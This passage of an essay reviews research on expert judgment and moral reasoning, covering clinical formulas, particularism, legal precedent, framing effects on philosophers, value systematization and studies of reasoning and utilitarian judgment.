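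Reyna explains such results with fuzzy-trace theory, which she developed with Charles Brainerd. According to the theory, people remember both the exact details of a case and its gist, or basic meaning, and experts rely more on the gist. A cardiologist may think "this could be a heart attack" where a student sees an age, a blood pressure and a description of pain. Her final decision then uses one cue, the gist, but she needed other facts to reach it and may have used as many as the student did.

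Mandeep Dhami studied a decision with more obvious moral consequences. In 2003, she published an analysis of bail hearings in two London courts. A short decision tree matched most of the decisions in one of them, using these questions:

1. Did the prosecution oppose bail or ask for conditions?
2. Did an earlier court refuse bail or impose conditions?
3. Did the police do so?

If the answer to any question is "yes", the tree predicts that the magistrates will refuse bail or impose conditions, and the remaining questions make no difference. If all three answers are "no", it predicts unconditional bail. The tree leaves out the seriousness of the charge and the defendant's ties to the community, although by law magistrates should consider both. But the police and prosecutors may have considered these facts in their own decisions. If so, the magistrates would be using the facts indirectly by trusting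 those decisions.

### Formulas that beat experts

Other researchers have compared experts with linear models, which multiply each cue by a weight and add up the results. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg reported a study of 29 clinicians who had to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. There were 861 patients, and each profile consisted of 11 scores. Goldberg built a separate model of each clinician, with the form

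$$\hat{J} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{11}x_{11}$$

where the $x$'s are the patient's scores and the $b$'s are the numbers that best reproduce that clinician's judgments. He then asked the clinicians to judge new cases and applied their models to the same cases. Kahneman and Klein report that the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

A model can beat the person it imitates because people are inconsistent, and often judge the same case differently on different days. Suppose a clinician's formula would correlate 0.40 with the true diagnoses, but her actual judgments correlate only 0.80 with her formula. If her departures from the formula are random, her judgments will correlate with the true diagnoses at

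$$0.40 \times 0.80 = 0.32$$

Some of her departures from the formula may reflect real insight, which the formula also removes. Goldberg's result suggests that most clinicians lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained through insight.

In 1979, Robyn Dawes showed that the weights hardly need to be right. On Goldberg's cases, the average clinician's judgments correlated 0.28 with the true diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models of the clinicians. A formula that weighted all the scores equally did slightly better than either, at 0.34.

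The findings extend well beyond one diagnosis. William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 studies that compared experts with statistical or other mechanical methods, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine. The mechanical methods were more accurate in 63 studies, the experts were more accurate in 8, and the other 65 found no difference. Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson reviewed similar evidence and asked how experts can "know so much and predict so badly" (their review is summarised in Hambrick, 1998).

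None of this shows that experts use few cues. A formula with 11 scores uses more information than most rules of thumb, and Kahneman and Klein attribute much of the advantage of such formulas to their consistency. The clinicians may have noticed plenty of detail but used it inconsistently.

### Different methods, same verdicts

Even if a formula reproduces an expert's verdicts perfectly, she may have reached them in another way. Suppose that a doctor admits patients to intensive care only if they have both chest pain and an abnormal heart tracing. We score each sign as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. If all four combinations are equally common, the linear formula that best fits her decisions is

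$$-0.25 + 0.5 \times \text{pain} + 0.5 \times \text{tracing}$$

This gives 0.75 for a patient with both signs, 0.25 for a patient with one and −0.25 for a patient with neither. If we treat any result above 0.5 as a decision to admit, the formula matches the doctor every time.

But she may never add anything up. She could ask whether the patient is in pain and look at the tracing only if the answer is yes, or she could recognise a resemblance to patients she has treated before. To find out, researchers would need to know which facts she looked at and in what order, or test her on cases where these methods would lead to different judgments. Dhami's tree may likewise predict magistrates' decisions without describing how they reach them. A magistrate might read the whole file, think about the charge and the defendant's family, and still usually agree with the prosecutor.

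Some experts interpret each cue in light of the others instead of just adding them up. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, asked two stockbrokers to rate the growth potential of stocks using 11 factors from standard financial reports. He analyzed their ratings with analysis of variance, which can detect whether the effect of one factor depends on another. Both brokers showed a substantial amount of this context-dependent judgment, which he called configural. For example, a broker might see a high dividend as a good sign in an established company but a bad sign in a new one that needs the money to grow.

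Using more context doesn't necessarily make an expert more accurate, though. Slovic later had eight experienced horse-race handicappers predict race results using between 5 and 40 facts. With more facts, they became more confident but no more accurate.

In three experiments, *Information integration in multiple-cue judgments* (1980) found that people used cues in much the same way whether they judged them together or separately. Some of the cues had a non-linear relationship with the thing being judged, as when a moderate amount of something is better than a little or a lot. People didn't start treating these as straight-line relationships when they had several cues to consider. This counts against one version of the idea that people fall back on adding cues because combining them in more complicated ways is a strain, which would be a direct example of limited capacity making judgment simpler.

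### When experience is a good teacher

Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating the errors of intuition and Klein studied its successes, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough to provide reliable cues, and she must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Fires and infections in babies meet the first condition fairly well. The future prices of individual shares don't, because any useful public information has already affected the price. Kahneman and Klein add that an expert's confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds.

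Feedback can also mislead. One of their examples is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but because he didn't wash his hands between patients, he infected them and made his predictions come true.

These conditions help explain why research on experts has produced such different results. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that decision researchers had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied experts in more stable fields, such as physics. He found that chess masters, test pilots and livestock judges performed well, while stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges performed poorly. Nurses, physicians and auditors did well at some tasks and badly at others. Larrick and Feiler,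 in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise develops only under certain conditions.

Bail decisions don't meet these conditions well. A magistrate may hear that someone she released has committed another crime, but she never finds out what a defendant she kept in custody would have done if released. She may therefore rely on three questions because she has learned little from experience, rather than because she has become an expert. Slovic's stockbrokers also worked in a field where it is hard to learn from experience, yet they used context in complicated ways. So how much context people use doesn't depend only on how much they can learn from experience.

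A lack of expertise can't explain Reyna and Lloyd's result either, because the doctors who used fewer kinds of information were also better at judging risk.

### Few cues per case, many in store

An expert can use few cues in each case and still depend on a lot of context, if she has learned which cues matter in which kind of case. Suppose a new doctor checks the same eight facts for every patient, while her experienced colleague recognises 200 kinds of case and checks three facts in each.

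| | New doctor | Experienced doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Facts checked for each patient | 8 | 3 |
| Kinds of case she distinguishes | 1 | 200 |
| Entries needed to write down what she checks | 8 | 600 |

Writing down what the experienced doctor checks takes 75 times as many entries, even without the cues by which she recognises each kind of case. She may take in those cues at a glance and be unable to name them, like the nurses in the neonatal unit. Her method would still seem simpler in an experiment that counts facts per patient. She saves attention by using more long-term memory, which makes her method easier to apply but longer to state. Learners whose attention was busy made a similar trade when they relied on remembered cases.

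She can make this trade only because she has seen enough patients and learned what happened to them. A doctor who rarely sees an illness, or never learns how her patients fared, can't build up that knowledge and has more reason to follow a short rule.

Choosing a few good cues can take a lot of knowledge even when researchers choose them for the expert. *The power of simplicity* describes a Michigan hospital where doctors sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit, although only about 25% had a coronary problem that warranted it. Researchers first gave the doctors a pocket calculator and a chart with some 50 probabilities. This improved their decisions, but they disliked using a tool they didn't understand. Two researchers then designed a decision tree that asks whether the heart tracing shows a particular anomaly, whether chest pain is the main complaint, and whether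 any other factors are present. The third question covers several facts at once. A doctor couldn't have chosen these questions without knowing a good deal about heart disease.

An expert may also watch for cues that hardly ever change her verdict. The psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book reviewed about 20 comparisons of human judges with formulas, imagined a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learned that he had just broken his leg would ignore the formula, but broken legs are too rare for a formula to include. If a cue matters for one patient in a hundred, the chance that it matters for none of nine randomly chosen patients is

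$$0.99^9 \approx 0.91$$

A study with so few patients would usually find no sign that the doctor pays attention to this cue. Kahneman and Klein consider the ability to notice an unusual case a mark of real expertise. Some physicians, for example, sense that a patient fits no familiar category and then deliberately search for the diagnosis.

To test whether experts have dropped most cues or are choosing among them, researchers could show experts and beginners a series of ordinary cases, then a similar case in which one unusual fact reverses the right answer. Experts who have dropped most cues should miss this fact more often than beginners working through a checklist that includes it. Experts who have learned when each cue matters should notice the fact and take longer over the case.

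## Can good moral judgment be written down as rules?

In *Virtue and Reason*, the philosopher John McDowell (1979) argues that a good person reliably knows what to do, but that no set of rules captures what she knows. A researcher might one day list the cues a doctor used to reach a diagnosis she can't explain, but McDowell thinks nobody could do this for moral judgment. If he is right, good moral judgment can't be stated briefly, however quickly a good person applies it.

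### McDowell's argument

The core of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. If a set of rules captured someone's view of how to live, applying the rules mechanically would always give verdicts she accepts.
2. However carefully she writes the rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes her as wrong.
3. In many of these cases she hasn't changed her mind since writing them.
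4. So the rules never captured her view.

McDowell's example is someone who misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend in trouble. Her concern for her friends, together with the fact that this one needs comforting, is enough to explain why she does so. But she might have had other concerns too, such as a promise to the host or a sister counting on her for a lift. A fixed ranking would explain why she acted on her concern for her friend instead, but McDowell thinks no ranking made in advance could cover every predicament. In his view, she sees her friend's need as the fact that matters here. He adds that seeing this can take effort, and that someone else can help by describing the case well.

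McDowell also denies that virtues are separate skills. A person who is only gentle with other people's feelings will sometimes act wrongly, because what matters may be someone else's rights. To be properly kind, she must also recognise what fairness requires, and the same goes for the other virtues. McDowell concludes that a good person has a single complex sensitivity. Her values fit together even though they don't all derive from one principle that she could write down.

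McDowell argues that moral judgments need not be arbitrary just because they follow no formula. He uses an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a pupil learns to add 2 and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. The pupil then writes 1004 and 1008, and thinks he is carrying on as before. Nothing he had written or said up to 1000 ruled this out. McDowell concludes that even in arithmetic we depend on a shared sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, so depending on it does not make moral judgments less rational.

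This is a good defence against the charge of arbitrariness, but it does not support the second premise. McDowell bases that premise on Aristotle's remark that generalisations about conduct hold only for the most part, and on his own view that the alternative is implausible. Baron, who is willing to treat utilitarianism as the standard, would say that when a good rule leads to a conclusion that feels wrong, the person should distrust that feeling. The premise also covers every possible code, including ones far longer than anyone has tried to write.

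### Dancy's particularism

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, accepted principles about what counts for or against an act, but not exceptionless principles about what to do overall, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*. In his view, having made a promise is always a reason to keep it, but other reasons may outweigh it.

Jonathan Dancy rejects even these modest principles. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* quotes his definition of particularism as the view that moral thought in no way depends on a supply of principles. His main argument has these steps:

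1. Outside morality, the same fact can support opposite conclusions in different contexts. If a wall looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red. For someone who knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, it is a reason to think the wall is blue.
2. Moral reasons work like other reasons.
3. So a feature that counts in favour of one act may count for nothing, or count against, in another case.
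4. Principles like Ross's give each feature a fixed direction.
5. So morality doesn't depend on such principles.

In one of Dancy's cases, someone borrows a book and then discovers that the lender stole it from a library. Borrowing a book normally gives you a reason to return it to the lender. Ross could say that the borrower still has some reason to return it to the thief, but that the library's claim is stronger. Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason at all to return it to the thief.

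Garrett Cullity, in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, discusses one intermediate position, a weaker particularism on which some features count for an act in one case and against it in another, while other features always count the same way. Cruelty is a plausible example of the second kind, since it is hard to think of a case in which being cruel makes an act better.

### How long is the list of exceptions?

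In *Principled Ethics* (2006), Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge accept that reasons can vary in this way but deny that this makes principles unnecessary. A principle can include its own conditions. "Having borrowed something is a reason to return it to the lender, unless the lender stole it" is still a rule, and it gives Dancy's answer in both versions of the case.

A particularist will expect exceptions to the exception. Perhaps the library has since given up the book, or the thief needs it for an exam tomorrow and will return it himself. So the dispute is partly about whether the list of conditions ever ends.

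Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that right acts must have a pattern in common. People learn words like "right" and "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases. Without a common pattern, no number of examples could teach anyone to recognise the next right act. McDowell had already considered an argument of this kind. He agrees that it is remarkable how much pupils learn from a few instances and a little explanation. But he objects that if a pupil has picked up a hidden formula, we still have to explain how she guessed it from so little. He prefers to say that people share a background that leads them to see the same similarities.

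Whether limited minds have simple values depends more on the length of the pattern their judgments follow than on whether there is one. A brain is finite, so a complete description of it would in principle include any such pattern. But a human brain has something like 100 trillion connections. At one character per connection and a million characters per book, the description would fill 100 million books. The learning argument gives us good reason to believe that a pattern exists, but very little reason to think anyone could write it down.

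Brad Hooker, another defender of principles, thinks particularism would also be bad for people. He imagines making a deal with a particularist who wants help now and promises to help him later. When her turn comes, she might sincerely conclude that, in these circumstances, her promise gives her no reason to help. People can often predict what an old friend will do without knowing any rule she follows, so Hooker's worry applies mainly to strangers. But people deal with strangers all the time, so they have a reason to keep some short rules even when they have mental capacity to spare.

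### Agreeing on cases but not on principles

The best-known evidence about how groups settle moral questions comes from the American commission on research with human subjects, which sat from 1974 to 1978. Its eleven members included doctors, lawyers and scholars of ethics. Albert Jonsen was a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin worked for the commission. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), they recall that members with very different moral and religious outlooks usually agreed about which research was acceptable but disagreed about why.

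Jonsen and Toulmin think the members managed this by comparing cases. A member unsure about taking blood from healthy children could compare it with weighing them, which hardly anyone objects to, and with deliberately infecting them with a dangerous disease, which hardly anyone would defend. She could ask which it resembled more, and in what ways. Jonsen and Toulmin conclude that people are often surer of their verdicts on cases than of any principle that might support those verdicts.

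However, they were describing their own work, and they favoured this way of doing ethics. One member, David Louisell, also published a dissent from part of the commission's report on fetal research. People who have to publish joint recommendations also have a strong reason to compromise. The commission also wrote the Belmont Report, which sets out three principles for research: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Its members could evidently agree on principles that were general enough to leave the hard choices to judgment.

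If Jonsen and Toulmin remember correctly, the members' verdicts are poor evidence of how simple their values were. One member might oppose a risky study because it would lower total welfare, and another because it treats children as tools. Both would vote against it, though only the first derives her verdict from a single ultimate value.

### Rules that grow by precedent

Judges also compare cases, but in legal systems that follow precedent, earlier decisions bind them. The philosopher John Horty has modelled precisely how this can make a rule more complicated over time. In each decision, the court identifies a reason $U$ that favoured the winner, while a set of considerations $L$ favoured the loser. From then on, courts must treat any reason that includes all of $U$ as outweighing $L$ or any part of it. A later court may decide however it likes, provided that it doesn't reverse one of these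 priorities.

Here is how a rule about broken promises could develop over three imaginary cases.

| Case | For payment | Against payment | Decision | Rule afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He promised | He forgot | He pays | People who break promises pay |
| 2 | He promised | He was ill | He doesn't pay | They pay unless they were ill |
| 3 | He promised, and she had spent money relying on it | He was ill | He pays | They pay unless they were ill and nobody had spent money relying on them |

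The third court could have ruled for either side, because the second case established only that illness outweighs a bare promise, and here the woman had also spent money. But if a fourth man were ill and nobody had spent anything, the court would have to excuse him, because making him pay would reverse the second decision. Horty proved that respecting these priorities is equivalent to revising the rules so that they still give the right result in every earlier case.

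The number of exceptions can grow very large. Twenty yes-or-no considerations can combine in 1,048,576 ways, though courts settle only the combinations that people bring to them and any that follow from those. The law reports store the exceptions, and a judge needs to read only the few cases closest to hers. Because the rule no longer has to fit in one person's memory, there is one less pressure to keep it short.

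Someone still has to find the relevant cases, and judges sometimes replace a confusing set of them with a simpler rule. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), Lord Atkin brought many special duties of care under one general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people one could foresee harming. The general duty is much shorter to state, but later courts have had to work out case by case what is reasonable.

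People with limited minds can together build a set of rules as complex as the law. But a judge may faithfully apply a legal exception she thinks is wrong, so we can't infer how complex her values are from the complexity of the law.

### How could anyone identify a moral expert?

If good moral judgment resembles expertise, some people should be better at it than others. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe moral expertise exists and think philosophical training contributes to it, though they disagree about what it consists of.

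This is difficult to check because an ethicist who advises a family to stop treatment never gets a result that proves her right or wrong, whereas a chess player finds out whether she won. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, point out that, according to standard accounts of expertise, people are unlikely to become highly skilled without accurate feedback.

Even without agreed right answers, researchers can check whether someone's judgments are consistent. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure for this in 2003:

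$$\text{CWS} = \frac{\text{discrimination}}{\text{inconsistency}}$$

Discrimination is how much a person's judgments differ between cases, and inconsistency is how much they differ when the person judges the same case again. Suppose two ethicists rate how wrong three acts are, from 1 to 10, on Monday and again on Friday. The first gives 2, 5 and 8 on Monday and 3, 6 and 9 on Friday. The second gives 2, 9 and 4 on Monday and 8, 3 and 7 on Friday. If we had only Monday's ratings, both would seem to draw fine distinctions. In an analysis of variance, the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is 36 for the first ethicist and about 0.04 for the second.

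A low score is strong evidence against expertise, but a high score is only weak evidence for it, because someone who judged every act by the culprit's hair colour could be perfectly consistent.

### Philosophers and the order of the cases

A related test is to change something that nobody considers morally relevant, such as the order in which people read the cases. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, did this with professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, using the trolley cases among others. Schwitzgebel (2011) gives the percentages who rated pushing the man and diverting the trolley as equally good or bad:

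| Group | Switch case first | Push case first |
|---|---|---|
| Non-academics | 53% | 68% |
| Academics outside philosophy | 55% | 71% |
| Philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a PhD and a background in ethics (91 people) | 50% | 75% |

People who read the push case first tended to condemn both pushing and diverting the trolley. People who read the switch case first often approved of diverting the trolley but still condemned pushing. The order of the cases affected the philosophers at least as much as everyone else.

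The order of the cases also seemed to change which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it, which would explain why pushing is worse. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, reports that 62% of philosophers who read the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the push case first. He suggests that some of them reached their verdicts for reasons they were unaware of and then chose a principle to match. A particularist objected in the comments that fitting principles to verdicts on cases is the right way to do ethics. Schwitzgebel replied that the problem was what had influenced the verdicts, since no philosopher would defend the order of presentation as a reason.

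Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the test with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. Half the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case, and had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question. Overall, 24% of participants rated the switch and push cases equally when the switch came first, compared with 45% when the push came first. Philosophers were no less affected than other academics, and neither reflection nor self-reported expertise in these problems reduced the effect. But the order no longer changed how many philosophers endorsed the doctrine of double effect (59% and 62%), so the earlier finding about principles is much less secure than the one about verdicts.

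Wording mattered even more than order. In one problem, a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme would save 200, while the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Other participants read the same options described by how many people would die. In problems like this, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described by lives saved, and 79% when they were described by deaths. For other academics, the figures were 43% and 83%.

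After judging one problem, participants judged a second with the opposite wording, and their choices moved towards those made on the first problem. A difference in the meaning of the words wouldn't predict that. This weakens the possible defence that people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than it looks.

Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing influenced both groups overall. The effect was smaller for the philosophers, but that difference could be due to chance. The philosophers did better on one case, in which a man can save five swimmers by diverting a shark towards a fisherman. Only the laypeople gave clearly different answers depending on whether the question mentioned the five being saved or the fisherman being killed. Wiegmann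 concedes that this result would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing several effects.

### Sensitive to context, or just variable?

The order and wording of cases aren't part of the situations a person is judging. If a philosopher judges the switch case more harshly because she has just read about a push, a full description of her verdicts has to be longer to include this effect. Her values are no more complex as a result, so we will mistake some instability for subtlety if we measure the complexity of moral judgment by how hard it is to summarise.

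Some of the distinctions people draw seem stable. In the 2015 experiment, about 55% of those who judged the switch and push cases rated them differently even in the order that encourages equal ratings, and about 21 percentage points more did so in the other order. In 2012, only 27% of philosophers rated them differently after reading the push case first, so the size of the stable group depends heavily on the study. Being told to reflect made people less likely to rate their two trolley cases equally (39%, compared with 54% of those not told to reflect). Reflection seems to have led people away from a single short rule, but it didn't protect them from the order effect.

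The order effect may come from an attempt to be consistent. *Let's not get ahead of ourselves* attributes this interpretation to Kumar and Campbell and questions whether the evidence supports it. Someone who has just condemned pushing the man may notice that diverting the trolley also kills one person to save five, and condemn that too. She would then be applying one simple rule to both cases, but the rule would depend on which case she read first.

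These experiments give us no reason to think that philosophers respond to more of the morally relevant context than other educated people do. They are weaker evidence about people who make moral decisions for a living, because the cases are a paragraph long, whereas a hospital ethicist knows the patient's history, meets the family and sees some of what happens afterwards.

The little evidence there is about hospital ethicists doesn't suggest that they all agree. Ellen Fox and Carol Stocking reported in 1993 that ethics consultants gave widely varying recommendations about life-prolonging treatment for patients in a persistent vegetative state. The research commission may have reached more agreement because its members had years to discuss their cases with one another, while the consultants were answering a questionnaire. Disagreement between consultants doesn't show that any one of them is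 inconsistent. Two consultants might notice the same facts, and each might give the same advice every time they saw the case, yet they could disagree because one cares more about preserving life and the other about what the patient would have wanted.

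## Does more thought make values simpler?

Some philosophers who have studied ethics for decades settle on a single principle, such as maximising welfare, while many busy people follow separate rules about promises, loyalty, fairness and harm. Contrary to the argument that limited minds drift toward simple values, they may be less likely to have them, at least when "simple" means that many concerns derive from one. Unifying one's values may take spare time and attention, and people without these may keep the assorted values they grew up with.

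### How people systematize their values

Ngo compares this kind of unification, which he calls value systematization, to the way physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Just as physicists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data, Ngo thinks someone revising her values balances simplicity against conservatism, or preserving the values and goals she already has.

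A toy model shows how this trade-off works. Suppose a woman prefers whichever set of principles has the lowest cost, where

$$\text{cost} = n + c\,m$$

Here $n$ is the number of principles, $m$ is the number of her current verdicts she would have to give up, and $c$ is how much she minds giving up each verdict.

| Option | $n$ | $m$ | Cost if $c = 0.1$ | Cost if $c = 0.5$ | Cost if $c = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
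| Keep all five of her concerns | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Keep only welfare and fairness | 2 | 2 | 2.2 | 3 | 6 |
| Keep only welfare | 1 | 6 | 1.6 | 4 | 13 |

If she hardly minds changing her verdicts, she becomes a utilitarian. If she minds a great deal, she stays as she is.

Limited capacity could lead her to hold fewer principles, or it could keep her from reducing them. If her memory were limited, she would have a reason to want fewer, though almost anyone can remember five. But before she can adopt a broader principle, she has to think of it, work out which of her verdicts it would change and decide whether she can accept that. If she has no time to do this, she will keep her five concerns even if $c$ is very low.

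Utilitarianism is Ngo's clearest example. Utilitarians start with much the same intuitions as other people but come to care mainly about welfare. This accounts for many of those intuitions and gives clear answers where the intuitions are vague. Utilitarians also have to accept conclusions that most people think are wrong, so Ngo thinks the theory appeals primarily to people who care far more about simplicity than conservatism.

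His other examples are less drastic. Someone with many separate concerns about how humans harm nature may come to think of herself as an environmentalist. But this may not unify her values very much. If a wind farm would reduce pollution but kill rare birds, being an environmentalist doesn't settle which matters more.

Ngo also suggests that many Westerners have systematized their morality around preventing harm, and value other moral foundations such as loyalty and purity only as means to that end. This would explain why they are less likely than others to condemn harmless acts like eating a dead person who had consented to it. But they would give the same answers if they had never cared about purity. A clearer case of systematizing would be someone who grew up condemning such acts and stopped after deciding that only harm matters.

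Ngo warns against generalising from morality, because people seem to have a stronger urge to systematise their moral values than their other preferences. Hardly anyone who likes olives, rice pudding and burnt toast looks for a principle that connects them. This counts against the idea that people unify their values to save memory, since tastes in food take up memory too. It seems more relevant that people expect one another to give reasons for moral verdicts and usually think those verdicts can be mistaken.

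### Why accept a theory that doesn't fit?

A commenter on Ngo's essay had asked years earlier why people accept moral theories that conflict with some of their existing values. Utilitarianism and egoism, for example, each account for many of our intuitions but not all. The commenter answered that people follow a heuristic: when most of a group of related intuitions fit a pattern, they treat the few that don't as errors and replace them with what the pattern implies.

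This works well for judging the sizes of shapes. Most people's guesses roughly match the shapes' areas, and someone who learns that one of her guesses doesn't match has good reason to change it. If people treat morality this way, the theory they meet first could have a lasting effect on their values. Two people with the same intuitions might become a utilitarian and an egoist because each accepted the first theory that fitted well enough, then dropped the intuitions that would have supported the other theory.

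A shape has an area whatever anyone thinks, but it is less clear what a moral intuition could be wrong about. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the most natural reason for preferring a simple moral theory to one that fits our intuitions better depends on there being moral truths. That reason resembles a teacher's inference that two students who hand in identical essays are much more likely to have worked together than to have written the same words by chance.

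Now suppose that ten kinds of act, such as injuring people and breaking promises, are all wrong. If ten unrelated duties explain this, each kind of act could have turned out to be either wrong or permissible, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations. If a single feature explains all ten, and there are ten features it could be, there are only 10 possibilities. In each case, exactly one possibility matches the facts, so if we treat the possibilities within each hypothesis as equally likely, the facts favour the single explanation by

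$$\frac{1/10}{1/1024} \approx 102$$

Someone who began by thinking unrelated duties 50 times more likely should therefore end up thinking a single explanation about twice as likely.

Someone who believes in many duties could reply that the 1,024 combinations were never equally likely, because injuring people was always a good candidate for being wrong. Zhao also allows that someone who is very confident in her intuitions, or who expected morality to be complicated, may reasonably reject the simpler theory. And if there are no moral truths, an unusual intuition may not be a mistake. A woman who drops her concern for loyalty because it doesn't fit her theory would then be giving up something she cared about rather than correcting an error.

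The commenter later suggested another explanation. To reason explicitly about our values, we must put them into words or symbols, and people can handle only so much complexity in that form. On this account, limited working memory does simplify values, but mainly in people who have enough time to reason about them. An experienced nurse can respond to a dozen features of a patient's situation without naming them. If she has to defend a general policy to a committee, she may settle for two or three principles and later come to judge by them.

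But explicit reasoning doesn't have to lead to a single principle. In the experiments on giving reasons that Kara-Yakoubian describes, thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral norms, and there are many such norms.

### Do people live by the theories they profess?

Other commenters doubted that people's values become simpler. One argued that people keep their complicated motives but profess simple moral systems, because these help them win arguments and make allies. He pointed out that following any simple system to its conclusion means behaving in extreme ways, which few of its supporters do. For example, a utilitarian who says everyone's welfare counts equally may still spend more on her daughter's piano lessons than on famine relief.

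The first commenter replied that people's intuitions and conduct do shift towards the moral systems they adopt. The critic accepted this, but thought that the shift was small and that people sometimes choose a system to justify what they already wanted to do. A single survey would not show whether someone's conduct or theory changed first, so researchers would need to question people before and after they encounter a theory.

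Regret might also help show whether someone has lost a value. Suppose the utilitarian cancels the piano lessons and donates the money. If she still feels she has let her daughter down, even though she is sure the donation did more good, she probably still cares about her daughter in a way her theory leaves out. This isn't conclusive, because a feeling can outlast the value behind it. For example, someone who has given up a religion may still feel guilty about working on its holy day.

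Another commenter thought simple moral theories attract people because Western education has, since the ancient Greeks, taught them to admire systems that derive a great deal from a few axioms. He expected people with little of this schooling to be more comfortable with a morality that doesn't reduce to a short list of principles. He offered no data, but the idea is testable. If he is right, students of geometry or physics should be more eager to unify their values than equally able history students with the same amount of time to think.

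### Reasoning ability and moral judgment

If people need spare capacity to unify their values, better reasoners might be more likely to judge as utilitarians do. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues tested for this link in eight studies in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (2020). They report 4,204 participants, but the sample sizes they list add up to 3,411.

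The first two studies gave participants ordinary sacrificial dilemmas, along with tests of reasoning, such as the Cognitive Reflection Test, or questionnaires about how much they enjoy and rely on careful thinking. Most measures had a slight positive relationship with utilitarian judgment, but the combined result was inconclusive. In a brain-imaging study of 50 people, those who gave more utilitarian answers had a thicker cortex in one area of the right prefrontal lobe that researchers associate with deliberate reasoning. Many other kinds of thinking involve this area, so the result is weak evidence of how people reached their answers.

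The remaining five studies, with 2,125 people, used process dissociation, which estimates the utilitarian inclination $U$ separately from the deontological inclination $D$. Four of them also measured reasoning with a game, so that the results would not depend on how rational people think they are. In one version, a player starts each round with one of two pairs of spaceships. In each pair, one ship always flies to a red planet and the other always flies to a second planet. After finding treasure on the red planet, a player who acts by habit becomes more likely to choose the same ship again. A player who plans ahead also becomes more likely to choose the other pair's ship to the red planet.

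On average, people who reasoned or planned more had a higher $U$, although only some of the individual measures showed a statistically significant link. Reasoning and planning had no overall link with $D$. Patil and colleagues take this as support for Greene's dual-process theory, but stress that their studies are purely correlational. Part of the link with $U$ could also come from careful reasoners making fewer random mistakes, which lower $U$.

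Even if we accept the link, it doesn't show that better reasoners have fewer values. They seem to care more about outcomes and just as much about not doing harm. Patil and colleagues also cite a study by Nick Byrd and Paul Conway in which people who did well on logical syllogisms scored higher on both inclinations. If these people had replaced several values with one, we would expect $D$ to fall as $U$ rose.

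Intelligence may make no difference to how utilitarian people's moral judgments are. *Bright mind, moral mind* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) combined three studies with 675 people in total. The 421 Belgian students in the first two had 12 minutes to solve as many of 45 logic problems as they could, and the 254 North Americans in the third took a ten-word vocabulary test. The overall correlation between test scores and utilitarian judgment was −0.02. In the main analysis, the data favored no link over the expected positive link by a factor of 7.2.

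They conclude that if deliberation does lead to utilitarian judgments, this depends on people's motivation to think rather than their ability. But they didn't measure motivation in these studies, and the results varied a good deal between studies. University students also differ less in ability than the general population, which makes a correlation harder to find. Still, if greater ability strongly encouraged people to judge by total welfare, the studies should have shown some sign of it.

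*Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Simpson, 2024) also reports experiments, which can test whether thinking changes people's judgments in a way that correlations can't. Participants judged whether to sacrifice themselves or another person for the greater good. Instructions to rely on reason increased utilitarian inclinations in both kinds of dilemma, and a preregistered replication found the same. This is better evidence of an effect than a correlation, though people told to use reason may give whatever answer sounds more reasoned to them. But Rehren's meta-analysis found that such methods had almost no effect on average.

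A utilitarian answer to a dilemma is weak evidence that a person's values are unified. *Contrasting two models of utilitarian reasoning* reports a study of 275 healthy older adults. It covered three areas where utilitarianism conflicts with common-sense morality: favouring oneself, special duties to people such as family, and other people's rights. The results partly supported a model in which utilitarian judgments have more than one dimension. For example, a man might approve of pushing someone off a footbridge to save five strangers but refuse to give any of his savings to save five others. He agrees with utilitarians about rights but not about self-sacrifice, so his judgments don't all come from the principle of maximising welfare.

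### Do political experts have simpler opinions?

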